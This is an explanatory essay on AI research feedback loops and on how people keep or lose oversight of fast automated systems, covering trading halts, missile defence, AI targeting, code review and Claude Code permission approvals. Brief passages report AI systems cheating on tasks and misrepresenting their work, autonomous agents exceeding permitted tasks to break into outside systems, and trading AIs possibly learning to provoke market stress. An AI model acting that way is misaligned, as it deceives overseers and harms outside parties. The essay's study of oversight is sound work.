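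In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. The two came out as substitutes in their basic model, but as complements in a second model that accounts for the size of the newest AI models.

The two models make different assumptions about how large an experiment has to be. If a company has ten times the computing power but its newest AI model is also ten times larger, it can run many more small experiments but no more full-size ones. A shortage of computing power therefore mainly limits researchers who have to test at full size. Chan and colleagues conclude that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow along with the AI models.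 They don't know whether experiments do have to grow. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and better methods might let them do it more often.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion (2026)* leaves these bottlenecks aside and considers when AI labour can replace human labour. Its model separates gains in efficiency, which let AI do more research on the same chips, from gains in capability, which let AI take over tasks that only people could do before. The model treats research tasks as complements, meaning that more output on some can't make up for a lack of others, so a company whose AIs only became faster would have to wait for its human staff to do the remaining tasks.

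Training time is a further constraint, since a leading model can take three months or more to train. If each new generation needed a three-month run and had to wait for the one before, a company could complete at most four generations a year, however fast its AIs worked between runs. It could partly get round this limit by training a finished model further, or by finding ways to train with less computation.

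### How strong is the loop in 2026?

Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic rated Claude as leading 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. They describe this as work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the figure needs an outside check. The company also reported finding no sustained two-fold acceleration of AI progress.

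These two findings are compatible. By Amdahl's rule, if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times faster. AI would have to take over at least half of the work to double the pace this way. In practice it also helps with work that people lead, which would raise the figure, while checking its results takes up people's time. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems still cheat on some tasks and misrepresent their work. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, although these take them hours or days.

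Cunningham and colleagues offer the most direct estimate of how strong the loop is. They calculate what happens to the pace of improvement when algorithms become 1 percent better and the company adds no people or computers. The total effect has two parts,

*a* + *b* × *c*

where *a* is the direct effect of better algorithms on the search for further improvements, in percent. It is usually well below 1, because the easy improvements are gone. The rest comes through AI itself. Better algorithms make AI *b* percent more capable, and each percent of extra capability speeds up the search by *c* percent. The growth rate keeps rising by itself if the total is above 1, and falls over time if it is below.

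In an invented example, *a* is 0.2, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 1.2. The total is 0.8, so progress would slow unless the company kept adding people and computers. If AI became more useful in research and *c* rose to 1.8, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate without these additions. The change could happen without a visible break, since AI would only have become somewhat more helpful.

To apply this to real companies, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate that the loop would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 9 percent per point would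 multiply productivity by 2.4, and gains of 15 percent would multiply it by four.

By this estimate, AI companies are not yet in an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and don't rule out the loop reaching the threshold soon, because the gain per point has been rising. Engineers may also misjudge how much AI helps them. If they overestimate it, the true figure is below 9 percent. Chan and colleagues also think the threshold is still ahead but probably getting closer. They mention tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

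Even a strong loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" progress, such as higher scores on tests of AI research, from "broad" progress on the tasks that matter in the wider economy. An AI could become very good at making training programs more efficient and still be a mediocre strategist. The takeover argument works only if the loop produces the strategic, social and technical skills that win power, and faster progress in AI research doesn't guarantee them.

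### How long do leads last?

So far no company has stayed ahead for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts 17 changes of leader from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median leader held first place for about seven weeks. It estimates that open models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best models.

Bostrom compares one project's lead over its rivals with the length of the "takeoff", the time AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts only hours or days, the leading project will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, others have time to catch up. If it lasts months or years, they might or might not catch up. Chan and colleagues' estimate of ten times faster progress within a year and a half falls in this middle range.

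The effect of a seven-week lead depends on how growth proceeds. If every company's systems double in speed every two years, a seven-week lead makes the leader's systems about 5 percent faster, and they will still be about 5 percent faster in ten years. In Yudkowsky's speed explosion, the same lead hardly matters at first. But when the leader completes its tenth doubling, a rival that started seven weeks later has completed only four, so the leader is 64 times as fast.

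Chan and colleagues' ten-fold acceleration lies between these cases. At that pace, a seven-week lead would equal 70 weeks of progress at today's rate. Open models that stayed four months behind would be more than three years behind by the same measure. So a long run of short leads doesn't show that later leads of the same length will be harmless.

Leads may also become longer. Companies have been able to catch up partly because ideas spread through published papers and engineers who change employers. A company that relied on AI systems to do its research could keep its discoveries to itself more easily, because those systems don't change employers. It might also stop selling its best model and use it only for its own research. Outsiders who rank companies by the models they can test would then not see the lead. Chan and colleagues, who want governments to require reports on how much AI research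 is automated, point out that companies already use the relevant systems internally first.

Other factors could also shorten a lead. A model is a file, so a spy who steals it gets what its owner spent years developing. If computing power limits research, a rival with more chips could overtake a leader with better software. A leader that looked likely to win might also provoke its rivals. Chan and colleagues warn that states might threaten or take preemptive action against a country on the verge of an intelligence explosion.

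They also suggest that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Cyberspace is a good example because an advantage in software takes effect almost at once. If the leader's AI finds flaws in a rival's networks that the rival's own AI won't find for another seven weeks, the leader can use them on the first day. A new missile defence, by contrast, would take years to build and test. Long before it was ready, a rival seven weeks behind would have an AI as good as the one that designed the defence, and could start looking for a way through.

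## Who decides when machines act faster than people can follow?

A country with a seven-week lead in cyberspace could attack at the speed of its programs, and its rival's staff would have no time to approve each countermeasure. Like the operator Wiener described, they would understand what a machine was doing only after it had finished. Traders and air defence crews have worked under this pressure for years, and software companies are starting to feel it. People in these fields still have a good deal of authority, but they use more of it in advance, by deciding what the machines may do and what will make them stop.

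| Field | What the machine decides | What people decide | What can stop the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | the price, size and moment of each order | the trading strategy and the limits on losses | an automatic halt, or staff who switch it off |
| Missile defence | which incoming missiles to shoot at, and when | where and when to switch it on, and what counts as a target | the operator, or the end of the permitted time or area |
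| Target selection | which people or places to propose | whether to strike, and how long to spend checking | a reviewer who says no |
| Software | what code to write and, increasingly, whether it passes review | what to build, and which changes need a human reviewer | a failed test or a reviewer |

### The crash of 6 May 2010

By 2010, computers handled most of the trading in American shares. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs can buy and sell within milliseconds, were also very active in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000.

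Share prices were already falling on 6 May amid worries about Greece's finances. The Dow Jones index was down about 1.5 percent by 2:00 p.m. in New York, according to testimony that month by the head of the SEC, which regulates American share trading.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, to hedge shares it owned. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the trader could have sold them as one block, used a broker or handled the sale personally. Instead, the trader chose a program that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many.

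The official account of what followed is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote it at length in *The Flash Crash* and add their own analysis of the E-mini trading records. The timeline below also draws on extracts and summaries in Mother Jones (2010) and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

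| Time in New York | Events |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling. |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. |
| 2:41 | The steepest fall begins. The E-mini loses more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings change by only about 200. The price drops 1.7 percent in these seconds. |
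| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's computer stops trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon starts to rise. |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the fall. |

Just before the pause, the high-frequency traders were mostly passing contracts to one another, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. The fund's 9 percent rule makes sense if heavy trading means that many people want to buy, but hardly anyone wanted to keep what they had bought. Under the rule, 27,000 contracts of this trading would still add about 2,400 to the fund's sales over the next minute.

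Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. In a common tactic they describe, a fast program detects, for example, that buyers at a price of 1,000.00 want only 100 more contracts. It sells them those 100 contracts and immediately offers to buy at 999.75. If the price falls, the program buys the contracts back and gains 1,250 dollars. If it doesn't, the program can usually get out within milliseconds without a loss. On the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders made 34 percent of all purchases in which the buyer accepted a standing offer, but 58 percent of such purchases among the last 100 contracts traded before a price rise.

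When this happens, slower market makers, the firms that always stand ready to buy and sell, lose money. They protect themselves by holding fewer contracts, so they are less able to absorb a large sale. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold about 84,000 more contracts than they bought, while long-term buyers took only about 50,000. The fund sold 35,000 contracts in those minutes, which is roughly the difference.

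Nobody decided that the E-mini should lose 5% of its value in five minutes. The fund's trader had chosen a rule for selling, other firms had chosen rules for making small profits and avoiding losses, and the programs applied those rules to one another's orders. Many private investors had also left stop-loss orders, which instruct a broker to sell once a price falls to a certain level, and these orders added to the selling when buyers were scarcest. People regained some authority when the exchanges later cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices, but they could not undo a missile strike in this way.

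### Price swings shorter than a human reaction

The flash crash took minutes, but many market disturbances take less than a second. The physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues collected examples in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012). As *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013) explains, they counted a fall if a share's price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and lost at least 0.8 percent, all within 1.5 seconds. They counted rises in the same way.

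Johnson and his colleagues found 18,520 such events between 2006 and 2011, or more than a dozen per trading day, spread over many shares. Crashes became especially frequent at durations below about 650 milliseconds, and spikes at durations below about 950. They compare this with the roughly 650 milliseconds a chess grandmaster needs to notice that her king is in trouble. They argue that below this timescale, the market changes from a mix of people and machines to machines alone.

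The swing was too fast for people to respond to, but that doesn't show that machines started it. A person can use up all the offers near the current price in an instant by placing one very large order. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which compares 2007 and 2008 with 2014 and 2021, also treats human traders' behaviour as a possible cause, though it agrees that staff have little chance to intervene.

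Some exchanges have tried slowing everyone down. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) discusses this idea, citing a new exchange, IEX, and a transatlantic cable laid to save five milliseconds per trade. IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds so that the fastest programs can't profit from prices it is about to update. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a signal, some 700 times longer. The delay therefore protects slow machines from fast ones but is too short to help a human trader.

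### What a trading halt does

The five-second pause on 6 May was also automatic. The exchange had programmed its computer to stop trading if stop-loss orders threatened to set off a chain of ever lower prices. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but the computer completed no trades (IFM, 2011). SEC slides from later that month show the rebound starting with this pause (SEC, 2010).

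In five seconds, a person can notice that something is wrong but can't telephone anyone about it. Kirilenko and colleagues think such a pause also helps by stopping trading programs from racing to get their orders in first. The programs all have to post what they are willing to buy or sell before anybody trades. This would keep their trades from setting off more trades even if no person intervened. One pause can't prove that, though, because the lower price might have attracted buyers anyway.

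Later rules leave more room for human judgement. If the price of an American share stays at a set limit for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes on every exchange. If the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, all share trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops again if the fall reaches 13 percent. At 20 percent, the market closes until the next day. The 7 percent rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. During a 15-minute halt, traders can read the news, talk to their managers and switch off a program they no longer trust.

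Badly chosen limits can cause the panic they are meant to stop. In January 2016 China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes when its main index fell 5 percent and closing the market for the day when it fell 7 percent. The two thresholds were so close that investors had a strong reason to sell after the first halt, before the market closed. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator dropped the rule that night.

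Halts also do little to change what a trading program has learned. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading programs might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. A halt would interrupt such a program for a few minutes, but the firm's managers would still have to find out why halts kept interrupting it.

### Missile defence

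A ship's radar might first detect a low-flying missile 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second the missile arrives in 83 seconds, and at 900 metres per second in 28. If ten of the faster missiles come at once, an officer who has to approve every shot has less than three seconds for each, even before subtracting the time the ship's own missiles need to reach them.

American policy takes this into account. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and attack targets on their own once someone activates them. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before its development formally begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The directive exempts from these approvals weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft against "time-critical or saturation attacks".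 To qualify, a weapon must have an operator supervising it and may select only "materiel targets", which include missiles but not people.

The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. In a 28-second attack, the crew can do little except watch and perhaps press stop. They made their real decisions earlier, when they switched the system on and chose where it could fire and at what.

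Those earlier decisions can be wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and British investigators found that its criteria for identifying missiles were too broad. A limit on time or area would not have saved the Tornado's crew, because the aircraft was within both limits.

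### Target selection

Armies choosing what to attack usually have longer than 28 seconds. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the doctrine says that "a human initiates actions" in current practice, and it envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

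If a person has to start a strike, a slow response delays it, but if the AI starts the strike and a person monitors it, the strike goes ahead unless that person intervenes in time. The same officer with the same screen would therefore have much less control under the second arrangement, and the faster the system worked, the less control the officer would have.

According to the doctrine, American forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI. The doctrine also describes serious moral and legal dilemmas and, as Mail.ru's *Bloomberg* reports, warns against relying too much on AI output without human control. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two positions are compatible because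 the official was describing the present.

The rules on autonomous weapons may soon change. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported that President Trump directed the armed forces in June 2026 to adopt AI faster. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report, adds that a presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its autonomous weapons policy. The existing policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Arms Control Association points out that neither the original version nor the 2023 revision explains what levels are appropriate. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, adds that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

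The best-known figure for how long reviewers take comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person that a program called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined every target independently.

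The officers also said that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people. Checking that many people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each. The longer checks would be a year's work for six or seven officers, whom an army at war could spare. If the officers' account is right, their commanders chose the 20 seconds when they decided how many strikes they wanted and how soon. The risk that a target will move during a 20-minute check, as a mobile rocket launcher might, can't explain a short check on somebody the army plans to attack at home that night.

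More time does not guarantee a good decision. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) defends human judgment over autonomous weapons, but it begins with Ramos's own Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight. Tired people under fire make mistakes that a machine might not. A longer check at least gives a reviewer the chance to look at evidence the machine didn't use.

### Twice as much code

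Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, which are sets of changes that someone else can review before they join the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to these reviews among 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year.

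They got there in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored. AI may not explain the whole increase, because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI.

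| Measure | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests (start = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (start = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Share with any human review | 89 percent | 68 percent |
| Share with a comment from a human reviewer | 39 percent | 21 percent |
| Share with an automated review | 19 percent | 84 percent |

The percentages don't show how much the totals changed. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 89 had a human review and 11 had none. By the end there were 310 for each original 100, and about 211 had a human review while 99 had none. Human reviewers therefore looked at more than twice as many changes as before, and the number no other person looked at grew about nine-fold.

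The reviews also became less thorough. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Meanwhile, the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61. Towards the end, the company began to let some changes through with an AI review and automatic approval, so AI, which had mostly been writing code and commenting on it, was now also deciding whether to accept it.

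He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in code quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and after an AI-authored change they were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature. These measures are crude, as the researchers say, and they miss security holes, code that nobody understands and faults that take a year to appear. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

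Public projects look similar. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of pull requests by AI agents in popular open-source projects, although a maintainer may read a change without leaving a comment. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 percent of the merged changes that people made with AI had no outside review or comment. Developers with little previous responsibility for the code got these changes merged faster and with less scrutiny than the projects' core members did.

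Faster coding also raises the number of code changes more than it improves the final product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40 percent. With agents that work alongside a programmer, the total gain reached 140 percent, and with agents that work alone, it reached 180 percent. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. According to MIT Sloan, downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

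Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. They estimate how easily AI effort can replace human effort, and their result corresponds to *p* = −3 in the previous section's formula for labour and computing power. If both kinds of effort start at 1 and human effort stays there, raising AI effort by 180 percent, to 2.8, raises output by 24 percent. Raising AI effort a million-fold raises output by 26 percent. The calculation gives the two equal weight, but with any similar weights, more AI effort soon adds little unless people also do more or hand over more of their work to AI.

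He's company took the second course. A company that removes human reviewers to work faster also loses their power to refuse work.

### Setting limits instead of deciding each action

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, set targets for how much review the rest get, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. Exchanges and air defence crews do something similar. In each case, people give up deciding each action but still set the limits, the pace and the conditions for stopping.

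The number of decisions makes it hard to avoid letting agents act within limits and referring only the exceptions to a person. In August 2026, the agents at Anthropic made about 370 decisions a second. If a person needed ten seconds to approve each one, the company would need 3,700 people on duty day and night. If the agents instead acted within limits, and one decision in 100,000 crossed a limit and went to a person, there would be about 320 cases a day. At ten minutes each, seven people could handle them in ordinary working hours.

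Those seven people would see only what the limits caught. A spending limit would not catch an agent that leaked a customer's data without spending anything. The fund's trader in 2010 limited the pace of the sale but not the price, and the program kept selling until 2:51, six minutes after prices had begun to recover. People who set limits have to anticipate what might go wrong, while someone who approves each action can also react to problems nobody anticipated, if there is time.

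They must also learn quickly that something has gone wrong. The damage a machine does before it stops is roughly

damage per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop it)

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent millions of unintended orders. Its staff took about 45 minutes to stop them, and the firm lost more than 460 million dollars, or about 10 million a minute. At that rate, a limit that cut the program off after one second would have held the loss to about 170,000 dollars. The SEC already required brokers to have automatic controls of this kind, and fined Knight 12 million dollars for lacking adequate ones.

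In 2026, autonomous AI agents several times went beyond their permitted tasks and broke into outside computer systems, and the companies running them noticed only days or months later.

Whoever sets the limits must be free to choose different ones. The chief technology officer in He's study could have asked for 50 percent more pull requests instead of 100 percent more, or for better pull requests. An engineer at the same company who had to double her output could hardly choose to read every line. So people at the top of an organisation can keep their authority while those lower down approve whatever the machine sends them.

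### When is it too costly to slow down?

Competition can leave no one free to choose the pace. Imagine two trading firms that can each check their orders for a second before sending them. If both check, or neither does, they split a 100-dollar profit equally. If only one checks, the other gets 90 of the 100 dollars. Unchecked orders sometimes cause crashes, which cost each firm an average of 10 dollars if one firm skips the check and 20 if both do.

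| | The other firm checks | The other firm skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| This firm checks | 50 dollars | 0 dollars |
| This firm skips the check | 80 dollars | 30 dollars |

Each firm earns more by skipping the check, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip it and earn 30 dollars each, when they would have earned 50 each if both had checked. A rule that makes both firms check slows them both, so neither loses its place in the queue, and each earns 20 dollars more.

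An exchange can impose such a rule because every order must pass through its computers. For this reason, Kirilenko and colleagues want exchanges to use short pauses more often. They prefer pauses to taxes or fees, which they expect the fastest firms to pass on to everyone else. If shares trade on several exchanges, a halt on one sends orders to another, so American regulators apply their halts to all exchanges at once.

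Unlike traders, countries at war have no exchange that can pause both sides. A navy that insisted on human approval for every shot would lose ships to an enemy that fired ten missiles at once, and no treaty would slow the missiles down. The enemy's speed matters less in target selection. A rival whose AI picks out buildings in seconds can make more strikes, but that doesn't shorten the time one's own officers have to check a building that will still be there tomorrow. Commanders who cut that check to a few seconds to match the rival's number of strikes are giving up accuracy. They may decide that this is worth it, but the rival's speed doesn't force them to do it, as an incoming missile would.

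Software companies can often wait too. If a feature will go out with next month's release, a day of human review won't delay it. Since 180 percent more coding activity led to only 30 percent more releases, many changes were probably not urgent. Security repairs are the exception, because once attackers' programs can find and use a flaw within hours, a repair that waits until Monday for a reviewer may come too late. Directive 3000.09 does not help here because it excludes cyber weapons. A company could let its programs install urgent repairs immediately, provided the programs can also remove them, and have people review the changes that can wait.

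## Do people hand over decisions when they have time to choose?

A reviewer who has until Monday to read a code change may approve it unread. Traders and missile crews leave decisions to machines because they can't keep up, but most decisions about loans, diagnoses and hiring can wait an hour or a day. The delegation argument that Joy reprinted also covers these less urgent decisions, because it assumes that people let machines decide when machines get better results. That would require people to recognize when a machine's advice is good and follow it for that reason, but in experiments they often follow bad advice and reject good advice.

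### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when available evidence shows it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, such as a doctor prescribing a drug because the software wrongly suggested it, and errors of omission, such as a doctor overlooking a tumour because the software didn't mark it.

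Someone who agrees with a machine may have reached the same conclusion independently, so researchers need to know what the person would have decided alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathology experts estimated what share of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The researchers checked whether each estimate was above or below 25 percent.

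In 560 assessments with AI, the experts switched to the AI's side of that line 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct answer in 38, so on balance the advice left them with nine fewer correct answers. The researchers put the rate of automation bias at about 7 percent, which is 38 out of 560. The rate must have been higher when the AI contradicted an expert who was right, because the 560 also include all the cases in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert.

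The experts gave way at a rate of about 7 percent with or without time pressure, although their errors seemed to be larger under pressure. The researchers had too little data left for formal tests, so these results are only descriptive. Still, they don't suggest that the experts would have given way less often with more time.

Effort may matter more than time in whether people hand over decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

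Training may help people reject bad advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public on easy identification tasks in which an AI gave wrong advice. The West Point group's odds of following that advice were about 61 percent lower. If members of the public followed it one time in five, for example, the West Point group would have followed it about one time in eleven. The true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent.

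Many experiments probably exaggerate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. All four had experts do tasks like their own work, and the studies that found bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Five of the nine hired workers on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, who had no stake in the outcome and good reason to finish quickly. But professionals who approve similar recommendations all day may also start to care mainly about finishing.

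### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm's predictions, especially after they see it make a mistake. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that people may want perfect predictions and have little tolerance for an algorithm's errors. The aversion is stronger when a task seems subjective, the stakes are high, or people can't see how the algorithm works.

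In 2015, the psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues found that people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even if they had also seen the model do better. They called this effect "algorithm aversion". In a follow-up published in 2018, they asked people to predict how well high-school students had done on a mathematics test and paid them more for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model that they knew was imperfect. About a third chose to use it when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could move each forecast up or down by as much as 10 percentile points.

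In another of their experiments, people were almost as willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by much less, so they seemed to want some control but not to mind how little. This makes algorithm aversion a weak defence of human authority. If a person can move a forecast by 10 points in either direction, the model still sets the 20-point range. An employer whose staff distrust a new program could win them over by letting them make small changes, while the program still made most of the decision.

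### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

If people always knew when to follow a machine, a person with AI advice would do at least as well as either could alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis that statistically combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well the two did together.

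The results use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Comparison | Average effect of combining people and AI (*g*) |
|---|---|
| With people alone | +0.64 |
| With the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| With the better of the two, on decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| With the better of the two, on creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be chance) |
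| With the better of the two, when people were better alone | +0.46 |
| With the better of the two, when AI was better alone | −0.54 |

AI advice therefore usually helped people, but the pair usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with one team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. At classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI again 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

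A little algebra shows why a weak reviewer does damage. Suppose an AI is right in a fraction *a* of cases. A reviewer corrects a fraction *c* of its mistakes but also spoils a fraction *w* of its correct answers. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *w*

With the bird pictures, the change was 17 percentage points. The AI was wrong in 27 percent of cases, so people must have corrected at least 63 percent of its mistakes, even if they never changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

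The reviewer improves accuracy only if *c*/*w* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). For an AI that is right 73 percent of the time, the reviewer must be more than 2.7 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. The required ratio rises to 19 when the AI is right 95 percent of the time, and to 99 when it is right 99 percent of the time. As AI improves, a reviewer whose skill stays the same eventually lowers accuracy.

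Two randomised trials by American medical researchers have since tested this with GPT-4, a language model much more capable than most of the AI in the meta-analysis. In the first, published in 2024, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In the second, published in 2025, doctors had to decide how to treat patients. GPT-4 improved their scores by about 6.5 points, which brought them roughly level with GPT-4 alone.

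Keeping a person in every decision is therefore a poor way to improve accuracy when the AI is better at the task. Dividing the work between them may be more effective. In over 95 percent of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference overall. But *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem.

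An accuracy score also leaves out some reasons for giving a person the final say. Vaccaro and colleagues mention that there are legal and ethical limits on automation, and that AI may not share human values. For example, a patient may prefer a treatment that offers fewer extra years but lets her stay at home, and even a perfect prediction of survival can't determine which treatment she ought to want.

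### What people approve when an agent asks

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked permission before taking actions such as running a command. Anthropic therefore has an unusually large record of how people use their authority over an AI. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests.

That doesn't prove they are careless, because most commands are harmless, and someone who read every request might approve just as many. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

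The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. Anthropic also published these figures to defend a change to its product. The figures are still strong evidence that people can have the power to refuse and rarely use it.

The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3 percent of its requests to take an action. Users may reject plans more often because there are fewer of them, they are easier to judge, or people have stronger opinions about them. Whatever the reason, people exercise much more control when deciding what the agent should do than when approving each step.

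A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. According to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions. jc-aiwiki, a website with notes on the study, puts the share above 40 percent among users with at least 750 sessions. These users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for beginners. With experience, people seem to approve fewer individual steps and instead watch for trouble.

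The study can't show that experience caused this change, since people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it early. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text reprinted by The Greek Courier, also cautions that the agent asks for approval each time by default. Some users may have disliked that setting from the start and only later changed it. The figures don't measure how many interruptions prevented harm.

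On 14 August 2026, a week after announcing the change, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, a separate AI check decides whether an action is safe, and can block it or refer it to the user. Anthropic reports that this check caught far more of the dangerous commands than its testers did. Users can return to manual approval, but a new user who never opens the settings delegates these decisions without choosing to.

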